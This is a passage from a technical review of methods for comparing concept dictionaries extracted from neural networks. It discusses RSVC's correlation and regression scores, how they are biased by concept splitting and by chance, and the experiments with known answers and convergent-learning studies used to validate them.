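The correction hardly matters for most sparse autoencoder concepts, because they are active on few inputs, but it matters more for the dictionaries in RSVC. In the comparison of extraction methods by Fel and colleagues, 44% of the NMF coefficients for a ResNet-50 were zero, so an average concept was present to some degree in 56% of the cases. Many of the nonzero coefficients may be tiny, whereas the formula assumes that a concept is either absent or present at full strength. Still, an even split of an RSVC concept probably gives a correlation below 0.71.

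Subtracting the means makes up for this by removing similarity that arises only because both concepts are common. If two unrelated concepts are each present in a random half of the patches, their similarity is 0.5 without the subtraction, but their correlation is 0.

Dictionaries can also differ through absorption, where a specific concept takes over part of a general one. Suppose the first dictionary has one concept for feathers and another for tail feathers, and both are active on patches that show the tail. In the second dictionary, only the tail concept is active on those patches, and the feather concept is active only on the rest of the bird. Let φ be the share of the first dictionary's feather concept's energy that falls on tails. In the idealised model of Suvorikova and colleagues, this concept has a similarity of √(1 − φ) to the second dictionary's feather concept and √φ to its tail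 concept. For φ = 0.3, these similarities are 0.84 and 0.55.

The similarity of 1 between the two tail concepts is misleading. They are active on the same patches with proportional strengths, but the second one now also indicates feathers. If feathers and tail are equally strong on those patches, the cosine between the two tail vectors is only 0.71. Measures that compare coefficients, including MCS, do not detect this change. A linear map easily recovers the feather concept, since its original strength equals the feather coefficient plus a multiple of the tail coefficient in the second dictionary.

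### What a maximum finds by chance

Although splitting lowers the correlation score, chance raises it. For unrelated lists of n independent numbers, the correlation has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1). The largest of ten independent draws is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying these two values gives the chance levels of about 0.05 for 800 independent patches and 0.22 for 50 independent images.

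The effective number of independent observations depends on the concept. Blue sky tends to fill several of a photograph's patches or none, so 16 patches from one photograph give little more information about it than one patch does. For sky, the effective number is therefore closer to 50, the number of photographs, than to 800, the number of patches. A tail takes up only a few patches and varies more within a photograph, so its effective number lies somewhere between the two.

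The floor also depends on the size of the dictionary. Counting only the 50 images, the expected maximum is 0.17 with 5 concepts, 0.27 with 20 and 0.35 with 100. MMCS values from dictionaries of different sizes are therefore not comparable, even when the images are the same.

On ImageNet, MMCS averages 20,000 maxima, which removes their scatter but not their upward bias. Each maximum has a positive expected value, so the mean is a very precise estimate of a number that is too high.

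Chance mainly raises low scores, so we can't correct for it by subtracting 0.22 from every score. If a concept has a true counterpart with a correlation of 0.8, the nine other candidates will almost never have a higher correlation by chance, and the maximum stays near 0.8. Chance therefore makes unrelated networks look somewhat similar but has little effect on the scores of similar ones. We can measure the score expected by chance directly by shuffling the rows of one table, which destroys any real relation.

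The regression score has no such floor when it is computed on images that were not used for fitting. Weights that fit an unrelated concept by chance will not predict it on new images, so the expected correlation there is about zero.

### One partner each, or a shared partner

MCS lets several concepts share a partner. Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared single neurons using both this rule and strict one-to-one pairs. Kornblith and colleagues call the first a semi-match and the second a bipartite match. *SharedSAE* uses the sharing rule as a baseline and notes that it gives an upper bound on any one-to-one assignment, because a concept's best match is at least as good as whatever partner an assignment gives it.

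Under ideal conditions, MCS is a lower bound on how well a linear map can predict a concept. It is always an upper bound on how well the two dictionaries match one to one. An MCS of 0.7 is therefore compatible with perfect linear prediction, and also with a one-to-one match much worse than 0.7.

The two rules fail in different situations. Suppose network 1 has ten concepts, each a narrow piece of one broad concept in network 2, and network 2's nine other concepts are unrelated to network 1. If the pieces are equally strong, the sharing rule gives all ten the same moderate score. Strict pairing gives that score to one piece and matches the other nine with unrelated concepts. Strict pairing therefore understates how well network 2 responds to the same things, while sharing overstates how closely the two dictionaries' lists of concepts match. Reporting the scores of network 2's concepts separately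 would reveal the nine unrelated ones.

Suvorikova and colleagues propose a compromise based on optimal transport. Each concept has a weight equal to its share of its dictionary's energy. Optimal transport distributes the weight of each concept in one dictionary among the concepts in the other, pairing similar concepts as far as the weights allow. A concept can have several partners, but the total weight matched to it can't exceed its own.

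If a concept splits into parts, the plan assigns each part exactly its share of the energy. The plan also shows when a match is one-sided. In two sparse autoencoders for the same small language model, it assigned 98.75% of the energy of one concept, for words such as "mom" and "dad", to a similar concept in the other dictionary, but this met only 54.76% of that concept's demand. The first concept is nearly contained in the second, which has plenty of other content. A single correlation could not show this, because it is the same in both directions.

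But a split still adds to the total transport cost, even though the transport plan represents it correctly. The cost of a match is 2 − 2 × similarity, so a concept that splits into two equal halves has a cost of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 2.

The choice of matching rule can change a conclusion. Suvorikova and colleagues tested whether the dictionaries of five autoencoders for the same language model disagreed more on stories about family than on stories about animals. Transport weighted by energy gave a difference of 15.0 standard errors. Matching each concept to its nearest neighbour gave 6.9, and the best one-to-one assignment gave 1.1, which is no evidence of a difference. Suvorikova and colleagues warn that the methods estimate different quantities, so these numbers can't be used to rank them by sensitivity.

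In their results on larger language models, the strongest concepts, which together held half of the energy, accounted for 16 to 29% of the total disagreement, while the weakest, which held a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40%. MMCS weights every concept equally, so if vision dictionaries behave the same way, weak concepts will lower the score more than their contribution to the activations warrants. This is probably less of a problem with ten concepts per class than with the thousands in those autoencoders.

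### What a linear map can find

The regression score avoids most of these problems, but it can err in the opposite direction. Without a penalty on the weights, the score stays the same if we first mix the neurons of network 2, the predictor, with any invertible matrix, because the linear map can undo the mixing and give the same predictions.

Kornblith and colleagues object to this invariance for two reasons. First, training is sensitive to the mixing, because gradient descent, the usual training method, first learns along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Second, the amount of variation along each direction carries information. Networks that start from different random weights end up with similar directions of largest variation, and therefore similar distances between images. Methods for transferring the style of one picture to another rely on those distances. An invariant score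 can't distinguish a pair of networks that match only in their directions of largest variation from a pair that match only in their directions of smallest variation.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds the example of batch normalisation, a common step that shifts and rescales each neuron. This is an invertible linear change, but it alters how a network behaves, so it isn't clear that a similarity measure should ignore it. RSVC does ignore such changes. It standardises every neuron before fitting, so a neuron with a thousandth of the usual variation counts as much as any other.

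RSVC isn't invariant to mixing, however, because the lasso penalises the weights of individual neurons. A concept encoded by a single neuron needs only one weight of 1. If a rotation spreads that concept evenly over 100 neurons, the map needs 100 weights of 0.1, which add up to 10, so the penalty is ten times as large. The penalised score therefore partly measures how few neurons a concept occupies, rather than only whether the network represents it.

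Kornblith and colleagues prove that when neurons outnumber examples, a measure invariant to invertible linear maps gives the same value for every representation whose rows are linearly independent. This is because an invertible matrix can turn any such set of rows into any other. Linear regression from such a representation can therefore fit any target perfectly on those examples.

Without the penalty, both a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 would fit RSVC's minimum of 80 patches perfectly. Adding patches reduces the problem only gradually. On the data used for fitting, least squares with d neurons and n patches explains about d/(n − 1) of the variance of pure noise. With 3,200 independent patches, the ResNet-18 would predict noise with a correlation of 0.40 and the ResNet-50 with a correlation of 0.80. These correlations would not carry over to new images, but without a held-out test, the wider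 network would appear to contain more of the other network's concepts, whatever those concepts were.

A wider network keeps some advantage even when predictions are scored on held-out images. With an extra neuron, linear maps can still produce every list they could before, and possibly new ones, so with unlimited data the best prediction never gets worse. A ResNet-50 may predict a ResNet-18's concepts better than the reverse partly because it has four times as many neurons. SMCS doesn't depend on how many neurons the other network has, so it doesn't correct for this.

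Kornblith and colleagues also tested whether regression could identify corresponding layers. They trained ten convolutional networks with the same design from different random starting points and matched each layer to the most similar layer of another network, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear regression found the correct layer in 45.4% of cases and linear CKA in 99.3%. Canonical correlation analysis, which is invariant on both sides, found it in 10.6% at best. The regression in this test used no penalty or held-out images, and it predicted all neurons instead of selected concepts, so RSVC's version should do better. On transformer language models, all the measures did clearly better than chance.

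A poor linear fit is easier to interpret than a good one. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) shows that a limit on how well a linear map can align two representations also limits their scores on CKA and canonical correlation. It also shows that a linear map always exists between two representations with the same similarities between images. These results concern whole representations, not single concepts, but they suggest that when the linear fit is poor despite enough data, the other common measures will not show strong agreement either.

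A regression can fit a concept well even if the network doesn't use that information. In a ResNet-50, a linear classifier turns the activations of the last layer's 2,048 neurons into scores for 1,000 classes, so it must ignore at least 1,048 independent directions in activation space. Activations can vary along these directions without changing any class score, yet the regression can recover a concept from them just as well as from the others. A ResNet-18 has only 512 neurons in that layer, so its classifier doesn't have to ignore any directions.

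A high regression score shows that a concept is available in the other network's activations, but not that it affects the output. A high correlation score doesn't show an effect on the output either, but it is less likely to reflect only a faint trace of the concept, because a factorisation with only ten vectors has to use them for patterns that account for a noticeable part of the activations.

### Translation and concept consistency

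The two scores seem to ask different questions, and Dhimoila and colleagues supply names for them. They assume that both networks have dictionaries with the same number of concepts in a fixed order. Each dictionary has an encoder from activations to coefficients and a decoder back to activations. For the same image, with activations a1 in network 1 and a2 in network 2, they define two properties:

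translation: decoder 2 (encoder 1 (a1)) = a2

concept consistency: encoder 1 (a1) = encoder 2 (a2)

Translation means that we can describe an image with network 1's concepts, then combine that description with network 2's concept vectors to get network 2's activations. Concept consistency means that each concept in the first dictionary has the same strength on every image as the concept with the same number in the second.

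If both dictionaries reconstruct their own network perfectly, consistency implies translation. The two encoders give the same coefficients, so decoder 2 returns the same activations for both, and these are a2 because dictionary 2 reconstructs perfectly. To conclude the reverse, we also need decoder 2 to be injective, meaning it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Otherwise, decoder 2 could return a2 for two different sets of coefficients.

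Translation can be perfect even when the two networks use different positions for the same concept. Suppose network 2's dictionary contains the vector for "tail" twice, in positions 1 and 2. Network 1's encoder puts tails in position 1, and network 2's encoder puts them in position 2. The decoder returns the correct activations either way.

Sparse autoencoders are prone to this problem because they usually have more concepts than neurons, eight times as many in the experiments of Dhimoila and colleagues. A linear decoder from a larger space to a smaller one can't be injective. Sparsity might help, since only a few concepts are active at once and the decoder only has to distinguish the combinations that occur.

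Training can nevertheless get stuck. Dhimoila and colleagues describe two autoencoders that learn the same concept in different positions. If they are trained only for reconstruction and translation, the easy solution is for each decoder to copy the concept's vector into the position that the other encoder uses. The concept then stays in two positions, and nothing in the training moves the encoders toward a shared one. They also found on real vision encoders that training for either property did not reliably produce the other.

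With linear encoders and decoders, the two properties do lead to the same result. Suppose the coefficients in each network must have mean zero and variance 1 and be uncorrelated with each other. Without such a rule, setting all coefficients to zero would count as perfect consistency. For two standardised lists, the average squared difference is 2 − 2 × their correlation, so making the coefficients as equal as possible is the same as making them as correlated as possible. This is canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pair of directions, one in each network, whose values correlate most, then the next such pair, and so on.

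Translation predicts one network's activations from the other's through a small number of intermediate values, a problem known as reduced-rank regression. This determines only the product of the encoder and decoder, not the two separately. Dhimoila and colleagues prove that when self-reconstruction and the same rule on the coefficients are added, the best encoders are again those of canonical correlation analysis.

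In the linear case, we can use consistency to detect that two networks share a set of dimensions, but not to identify which directions within that set are the concepts. If we rotate the coefficients of both networks in the same way, so that "tail" and "sky" become two mixtures of tail and sky, the difference between the networks' coefficients stays the same size. Sparsity and non-negativity single out individual concepts, but they also take us outside the linear case.

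RSVC falls between the two. Its dictionaries have ten concepts in a layer with hundreds of neurons, so the decoder is injective as long as the ten vectors are linearly independent, but ten vectors can't reconstruct the whole layer perfectly. Near-duplicate concepts can also hide differences in the coefficients when the match is only approximate. With the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), switching a coefficient of 1 from one concept to the other changes the reconstructed activations by only 0.1, so translation looks almost perfect even though the coefficients disagree completely.

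The correlation score (MCS) is closer to concept consistency, since both compare the coefficients of individual concepts. But MCS pairs each concept with whichever one correlates with it most, allows several concepts to share a partner, and ignores differences of scale. High MCS values are evidence of consistency only if the best matches are also one-to-one, and even then only up to the order and scale of the concepts.

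The regression score is closer to translation. If network 2's neurons predict all ten of network 1's concepts well, we can multiply the predictions by network 1's concept vectors and recover the part of network 1's activations that its dictionary captures. However, RSVC fits a separate map from network 2's neurons to each of network 1's concepts, whereas translation has to go through network 2's own concepts. If those concepts merge ears and snouts but the neurons distinguish them, the regression score for ears can be 1 even though translation through the dictionaries loses the distinction.

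## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Trained networks rarely meet the conditions of a proof exactly, so the scores also need practical tests. Because nobody has a list of the concepts that two real networks share, researchers build cases in which they control what the networks or dictionaries have in common, then check whether a score, or a related method, gives the right answer.

### A pink square on pictures of a duck

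Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s from scratch on NABirds, a dataset of bird photographs labelled by species, after adding a pink square of 20 by 20 pixels at a random position in some of the images. For the first network, which we can call the clue network, the square appeared on 70% of the images of the Common Eider, a sea duck, which made it a strong clue to the species. For the second, the noise network, it appeared on 50% of the images of every species, so it was only noise. Both networks were about 34% accurate on the test images, where every Common Eider had a square.

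Every test image of the duck contains the square, but a square placed at random in a 224-pixel image touches only about two of the 16 patches on average. A concept for the square can therefore be strong on some patches and absent from the rest.

The clue network's dictionary for the Common Eider had such a concept, with its highest coefficients on patches that show the square. Kondapaneni and colleagues tried to predict these coefficients from the noise network's activations, but the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients was about zero. The noise network's activations predicted two of the clue network's other concepts for the same species very well, one for the bird's black and white pattern and one for the water behind it, so the near-zero correlation can't be explained by a general failure of the linear map between these two networks.

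The right answer is slightly uncertain, because training made the square useless to the noise network but doesn't guarantee that the last layer has no trace of it. If the score had been 0.5, we couldn't have told whether the score was wrong or the network had kept the information without using it. A score of zero avoids this problem, although the lasso penalty may have hidden a faint trace.

The test is also easy. Nothing else in a bird photograph resembles a pink square, and training strongly favored representing the square in one network and discouraged it in the other. Most differences between real networks are probably matters of degree.

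The experiment tests only concept regression (CMCS), not the correlation score (MMCS). The correlation score would probably be low for the square too, but a low score would be weaker evidence, since splitting can also cause it. A good test of the correlation score would use two networks that both rely on the square and check whether the score stays high.

### Networks whose training differs by known amounts

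Kondapaneni and colleagues also changed the training of a ResNet-18 in four ways. They used concept regression on the last layer to compare each resulting network with the same base network, trained on NABirds.

| Change to the training | Concepts with low similarity |
|---|---|
| Different random seed | Few |
| 169 waterbird classes removed | Slightly more |
| Stanford Cars (photographs labelled by car model) added | Many more, in both directions |
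| Pretraining on ImageNet before NABirds | The most |

Here we know only the expected order of the results, with larger changes to the training producing more dissimilar concepts. The results fit this order, but we have no independent measure of how large each change is. Before seeing the results, someone could reasonably have guessed that removing 169 bird classes would matter more than adding cars.

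The waterbird result surprised Kondapaneni and colleagues. After training the network without waterbirds, they froze all of it except the classifier, which they retrained on every species. Although its accuracy was 25%, compared with 34% for the base network, only slightly more concepts were dissimilar. Two networks can therefore differ by nine percentage points in accuracy and still have mostly similar concepts. Perhaps a network can learn most of what it needs to describe a duck, such as feathers, beaks and water, from other birds. The details that distinguish one kind of duck from another may be in the part of the activations that ten concepts per class don't capture.

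Adding cars to the training data raised dissimilarity in both directions. As expected, the network trained on both birds and cars had concepts that the base network couldn't predict. One was a racing stripe associated with the Shelby Mustang, which the base network sometimes confused with the colour blue. But the network with cars also predicted the base network's concepts less well, which was surprising because it was trained on the same birds.

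The pictures only partly explain this. Many of the base network's poorly predicted concepts came from bird classes and had no clear theme, though one was loosely related to sandy textures. Two of its concepts for car classes responded to cars of one colour, orange or yellow, regardless of model. The base network's features had never been trained on cars, so its responses to them are side effects of features for birds, and there is no reason to expect another network to reproduce them. Learning to distinguish car models may also have changed the features used for birds, since both tasks share the same 512 neurons in the last layer.

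Kondapaneni and colleagues say that their explanation is incomplete, and they chose some of the examples by hand because those were the easiest to interpret. Still, the result shows that even a network trained on strictly less data can have concepts that the other network lacks. So if network 2 predicts network 1's concepts poorly, network 1 has not necessarily learned more.

Kondapaneni and colleagues found a similar ordering in vision transformers. They took one network pretrained with DINO and one with MAE, two methods that use images without labels, and fine-tuned both on NABirds. The average regression score between the two networks was 0.80, and it was 0.80 again when they repeated both fine-tunings with another seed. Two DINO networks fine-tuned with different seeds had an average score of 0.89, so changing only the fine-tuning seed can bring the score noticeably below 1. These two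 networks started from the same pretrained weights, and two networks trained from scratch might well score lower.

### Factors that are shared by construction

In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the training but not the concepts it produced. Dhimoila and colleagues went further and generated artificial activations from known factors, so they could check each concept against the factor it should represent.

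The experiments use two sets of artificial activations, called views, which stand in for two networks. Each example in a view is a list of 64 numbers, the sum of four active factors out of 32 and a little noise. Each factor has its own direction and a random strength. A shared factor has the same strength in both views but a different direction in each. A private factor belongs to one view and varies independently of the other.

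Dhimoila and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on each view, with 50,000 examples. In some pairs, each autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct its own view. Other pairs had an additional objective, either translation (decoding one view's coefficients with the other view's decoder should give the other view's activations) or consistency (the two sets of coefficients should be equal).

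The main measure was the share of shared factors that ended up in the same numbered position, or slot, in both autoencoders. A slot counted as representing a factor if their correlation was at least 0.8. These are averages over five runs:

| Training objective | All 32 factors shared | 8 shared, 24 private in each view |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction and consistency | 0.075 | 0.100 |
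| Reconstruction and translation | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| All objectives combined | 0.950 | 0.975 |

The combined version also included objectives that match the distributions of the two views without paired examples. On their own, these objectives gave a recall of at most 0.05.

Training for equal coefficients did very badly at producing them, probably because of the way each objective acts on a slot. Suppose slot 5 represents factor A in view 1 and factor B in view 2. When A is present, the translation objective passes slot 5's coefficient from view 1 to view 2's decoder, and the resulting error pulls view 2's vector for slot 5 toward A. View 2 can't keep using the slot for B without causing errors, so the two autoencoders have to use it for the same factor.

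The consistency objective instead compares the two coefficients for slot 5. When A is present, the slot is active in view 1 and usually inactive in view 2. These autoencoders set all but the strongest coefficients to zero, and training can't adjust a coefficient that has been set to zero. The objective can therefore weaken the slot in view 1 but can't easily activate it in view 2. It also had a weight of only 0.1, compared with 1 for translation.

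The number of slots also helped translation. Each autoencoder had exactly enough slots for the shared factors and the private factors of both views, or 32 slots when all factors were shared and 56 when eight were shared. The decoder therefore had no spare slot in which to store a second copy of a vector, and such copies let translation succeed without consistency.

Training for translation lost its advantage on real vision encoders, which were tested with much larger dictionaries than the artificial data and a weight of 1 for consistency. Dhimoila and colleagues scored consistency by testing whether probes and edits based on one network's concepts also worked with the other's. Training for consistency scored 0.60, and training for translation scored 0.22.

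On artificial data with eight shared factors, the translation objective lowered the share of variance that the autoencoders explained from 0.994 to 0.847, although they still recovered 98.8% of the private factors. When the views had no factors in common, neither translation nor consistency training produced a slot that passed the statistical test for sharing. Even with the combined objective, translating a small change along a shared factor gave a change whose average cosine with the correct direction was only about 0.4.

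Translation and consistency are training objectives here and change what the autoencoders learn, whereas RSVC only compares finished dictionaries, so the table doesn't show which of RSVC's two scores is better. RSVC's correlation score also ignores slot numbers. If a slot in each autoencoder has a correlation of 0.95 with the same factor, the two slots must have a correlation of at least 0.80 with each other, whatever their slot numbers. The autoencoders trained only for reconstruction could therefore have a high MMCS despite a recall of 0.025.

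Concept regression should also do well on these data, because with 32 random directions in a space of 64 dimensions, a linear map can separate the factors almost perfectly. Real activations may contain far more concepts than dimensions, which would make both tasks harder.

When all factors were shared and the autoencoders were trained only to reconstruct, an average of 25.8 of the 32 slots had a statistically significant correlation with the same slot in the other view without representing the same factor. These correlations can be tiny. Exactly four factors are active in every example, so the presence of one makes the others slightly less likely. This gives two different factors a correlation of about -0.02, which is statistically significant with 20,000 test examples. With enough patches, a correlation between two vision concepts can likewise be significant but far too weak to count as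 a match.

### Extracting concepts twice from the same network

Two networks' concept dictionaries can disagree because the networks differ or because the extraction varied between runs. Extracting concepts repeatedly from one unchanged network is a useful control, since any disagreement then comes from the extractor.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale with GPT-2, a language model. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 concepts, on the same layer. All received the same activations in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a concept as reappearing in another autoencoder if its vector had a cosine of at least 0.7 with some concept vector there.

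The average concept reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of concepts were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of them, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. The unstable concepts were also less important. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing four times as many of them damaged the reconstruction less.

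The space that the unstable concepts span was much more reproducible than the concepts themselves. Its main directions in one autoencoder were a good approximation of the corresponding space in the others. This is possible because many different sets of vectors can span the same space. For example, one dictionary could contain (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and another could contain these four:

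(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, -½, -½), (½, -½, ½, -½), (½, -½, -½, ½)

The two dictionaries span the same four dimensions, but no vector in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any vector in the other, so none would count as reappearing.

Gerasimov and colleagues checked this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They placed 20 of the features in a single plane and let the other 80 point in any direction. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a small space is therefore enough to make concepts unstable, though other causes may also contribute in GPT-2.

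They also repeated the extraction on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, and the share of stable concepts fell sharply. The stability in the trained model therefore reflects something it learned. Automatically written descriptions of the random model's concepts could still score well, so a plausible description is not evidence that a concept will reappear.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data instead. They compared autoencoders trained on small samples of a language model's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Under their strict criterion, concepts were paired one-to-one, and a pair matched only if the cosine between the encoder vectors and the cosine between the decoder vectors were both above 0.7. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, 2% of concepts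 met this criterion after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. At 5 million tokens, the autoencoder already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full-data version. Two autoencoders can therefore reconstruct the same network's activations about equally well with mostly different concepts.

Their looser criterion required only that the encoder and decoder vectors match the same partner. By that standard, 67% of concepts had a counterpart after 5 million tokens. But a best match always exists, so finding one means little until we know how good it is. The paired concepts can have quite different meanings. Ghosh and colleagues give an example from another autoencoder, in which a concept for medical words was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

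The percentages from these two studies do not carry over to RSVC, because the studies concern language models and dictionaries with thousands of concepts, and they match vectors by cosine instead of coefficients by correlation. Non-negative matrix factorisation was also fairly stable in the comparison by Fel and colleagues. But it would be easy to run the same control for RSVC by extracting two dictionaries from the same network, using different images or starting points, and calculating the MMCS between them. If it were 0.85, an MMCS of 0.80 between two different networks would be weak evidence of a difference.

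RSVC's same-model score (SMCS) does not provide this control because it does not use a second extraction. Concept regression is less exposed to the problem because each prediction involves only one dictionary, but an unstable extraction would still change which concepts receive a score.

### Can regression identify a known network?

Neuroscientists have used linear regression for years to decide which artificial network best resembles the brain. Han, Poggio and Cheung tested whether this method would find the right network if it were among the candidates in *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023). They replaced the brain recordings with activations from a known network, then tried to predict these from the activations of six candidate networks. One candidate had the same architecture as the target, usually with a different random seed.

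Their procedure resembles concept regression but predicts single neurons, 3,000 per layer, using 3,200 images of artificial objects. It uses ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, and scores the predictions by their correlation with the neurons' actual responses on held-out images. The correct architecture had the highest median score for most layers, but a different one scored higher for several layers of three networks, including ResNet-18. Some ResNet-18 layers were best predicted by CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into it. The same mistake in a study of a brain would suggest recurrent connections that do not exist.

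In this test, the "right answer" is an architecture. Two networks with different architectures might have more similar activations in some layer than two networks with the same architecture but different seeds. In that case the regression would have measured similarity correctly, but the conclusion about architecture would be wrong.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) chose the correct architecture for every target that Han and colleagues tested, although some wrong candidates came close. Its advantage over regression disappeared in a harder test, in which the candidates did not include the target's architecture and the task was to tell whether the target was a convolutional network or a transformer. The two groups of candidates did not differ significantly for 15 target layers with CKA and for 10 with regression. Photographs and images of objects distinguished the candidates better than textures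 and noise did.

Later work made the test more realistic by adding the variability of human responses. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used a dataset in which people chose the odd one out of three pictures. They fitted a linear transformation to each of 20 vision networks to predict these choices, and then used each fitted network to generate artificial choices. Finally, they fitted all 20 networks from scratch to each set of artificial choices and checked whether the network that had generated the choices predicted them best.

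With 4.2 million artificial choices for training, the correct network made the best predictions less than 80% of the time. With 100,000, a more typical number for an experiment, it did so less than half the time. Limiting every network to 500 dimensions did not help, so differences in the number of fitted weights were not the only problem. Networks were harder to identify when the linear transformation had greatly changed the distances between their representations of images. A flexible map can improve a network's predictions by removing the differences that would identify it. Avitan and Golan found that more restricted maps made the networks easier to tell apart but predicted the human choices less well.

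RSVC has an easier task in some ways, because network activations have no trial-to-trial noise and the lasso restricts the map. The experiment by Han and colleagues is therefore the closer comparison. RSVC also differs in what it measures, which is whether a network contains the information about a concept in a linear form. If a network with the wrong architecture predicts the concept well, it does contain that information, so the score is correct. However, it would be a mistake to rank networks by their average CMCS and conclude that the highest-ranked one works in the same way as the target.

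Averages can also hide which concepts a network predicts well. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) found that two sources can predict a person's brain responses almost equally well while recovering different dimensions of those responses. Similarly, two networks could each have an average CMCS of 0.8 with a third network, even if one fails on tails and the other on backgrounds. RSVC's separate scores for each concept would reveal this difference.

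Han and colleagues suggested designing images to separate the candidates. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) tested this idea in simulations with faces. The simulations identified the correct model more often with images chosen because the models disagreed about them than with randomly chosen images. RSVC's pool includes images that only one of the two networks assigned to the class, but RSVC does not select images for this disagreement. If the networks agree on most of the pool, a concept they represent differently may affect only a few patches and barely lower either score.

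## Both scores applied to the same trained networks

Even without an answer key, we can compute a matching score and a regression score for the same pair of trained networks and see where they disagree. Researchers did this with single neurons ten years before RSVC did it with concepts, and the older results help us interpret the newer ones.

### Four networks that differ only in their random start

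In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether networks that perform equally well have learned the same features. They trained four copies of one convolutional network on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights. The network follows the design of AlexNet (2012), with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected layers. Each copy classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly. Most of the published comparisons are between the first two copies, Net1 and Net2.

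Li and colleagues treated each channel of a convolutional layer as one neuron. They correlated every neuron in a layer of Net1 with every neuron in the same layer of Net2, across all positions in all validation images. They then paired the neurons in two ways. Semi-matching lets neurons share a partner, as RSVC's maximum concept similarity (MCS) does, while one-to-one matching gives each neuron a different partner.

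For most neurons in conv1, both rules gave the same partner, and the best pairs had correlations near 1. Where the rules gave different partners, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks use different numbers of neurons for the same thing. If Net1 has six neurons for human faces and Net2 has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. When they grouped the neurons of both networks by correlation, they found cases like this, such as four conv2 neurons in Net1 and three in Net2 that respond to green objects.

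The choice of correlation as the measure made little difference. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, and seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same. Chance is also unlikely to explain the matches, because with 50,000 validation images, the best of 384 unrelated neurons would reach a correlation of only about 0.01.

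Many neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. To test whether a combination of neurons would do better, Li and colleagues trained a mapping layer, which predicts each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of all the neurons in the same layer of the other network, at the same position in the image. A lasso penalty pushed most of the weights to zero. They scored the map by its squared error, after scaling the neurons so that each counted equally.

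| Layer | Neurons | Share with no match above 0.5 | Lowest error of the map | Error under the strongest penalty | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.162 | 0.517 | 69% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.337 | 0.514 | 34% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.383 | 0.496 | 23% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.423 | 0.488 | 13% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.436 | 0.477 | 9% |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, roughly shows how well the map worked. Under the strongest penalty, the error is close to 0.5 in every layer, presumably because almost all the weights are zero. We can therefore treat this error as that of a map that predicts nothing.

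In the first two layers, a few neurons predicted nearly as well as the whole layer. With a moderately strong penalty, the map used an average of 4.7 neurons per prediction in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. Li and colleagues conclude that these layers use a mixed code, in which some features sit in a single neuron and others spread over a small group. But the conv2 error at that penalty was 0.392, only about a quarter below the error of a map that predicts nothing, and using the whole layer did little better.

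The map did poorly in conv3 to conv5 even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues drew no conclusion from this. The two networks might have learned different features in these layers, or the training of the map might have gone wrong.

Their results suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. Any map that can be learned with a penalty can also be learned without one, so the lowest possible error on the same data can't be higher without the penalty. Yet in conv3 the error was 0.434 without a penalty and 0.383 with a small one. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because the map has only 384 inputs and every image supplies 169 positions. More likely, training stopped after 4,500 steps, before the map reached its lowest possible error.

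### Different neurons, same features

Later work suggests that deep layers are more alike than these matches imply. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, made a similar comparison with pairs of ResNets and pairs of VGG networks, an older convolutional family. Each pair again differed only in its random start. They used three kinds of map, from strict to flexible: a one-to-one matching, a rotation (with reflections allowed) and an unrestricted linear map. More flexible maps gave higher correlations at every layer, but all three scores fell with depth.

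Kapoor and colleagues reported alignment above 0.5 for deep layers. That figure can't include the one-to-one matching, whose lowest score in any layer was between 0.20 and 0.29 for the networks trained on ImageNet. But it does show that linear maps between deep layers can work, which makes the 2015 failure seem less likely to be a property of deep layers themselves. The studies had different designs, so this isn't proof.

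The rotation did almost as well as the unrestricted map, so a linear map improves on a matching mostly by rotating the axes. The two networks arrange the images in nearly the same way, but their neurons correspond to different axes.

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) proposes that the axes differ because of superposition. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by using each neuron for several features. Two networks can then mix the same features differently, which lowers the correlations between individual neurons across the two networks.

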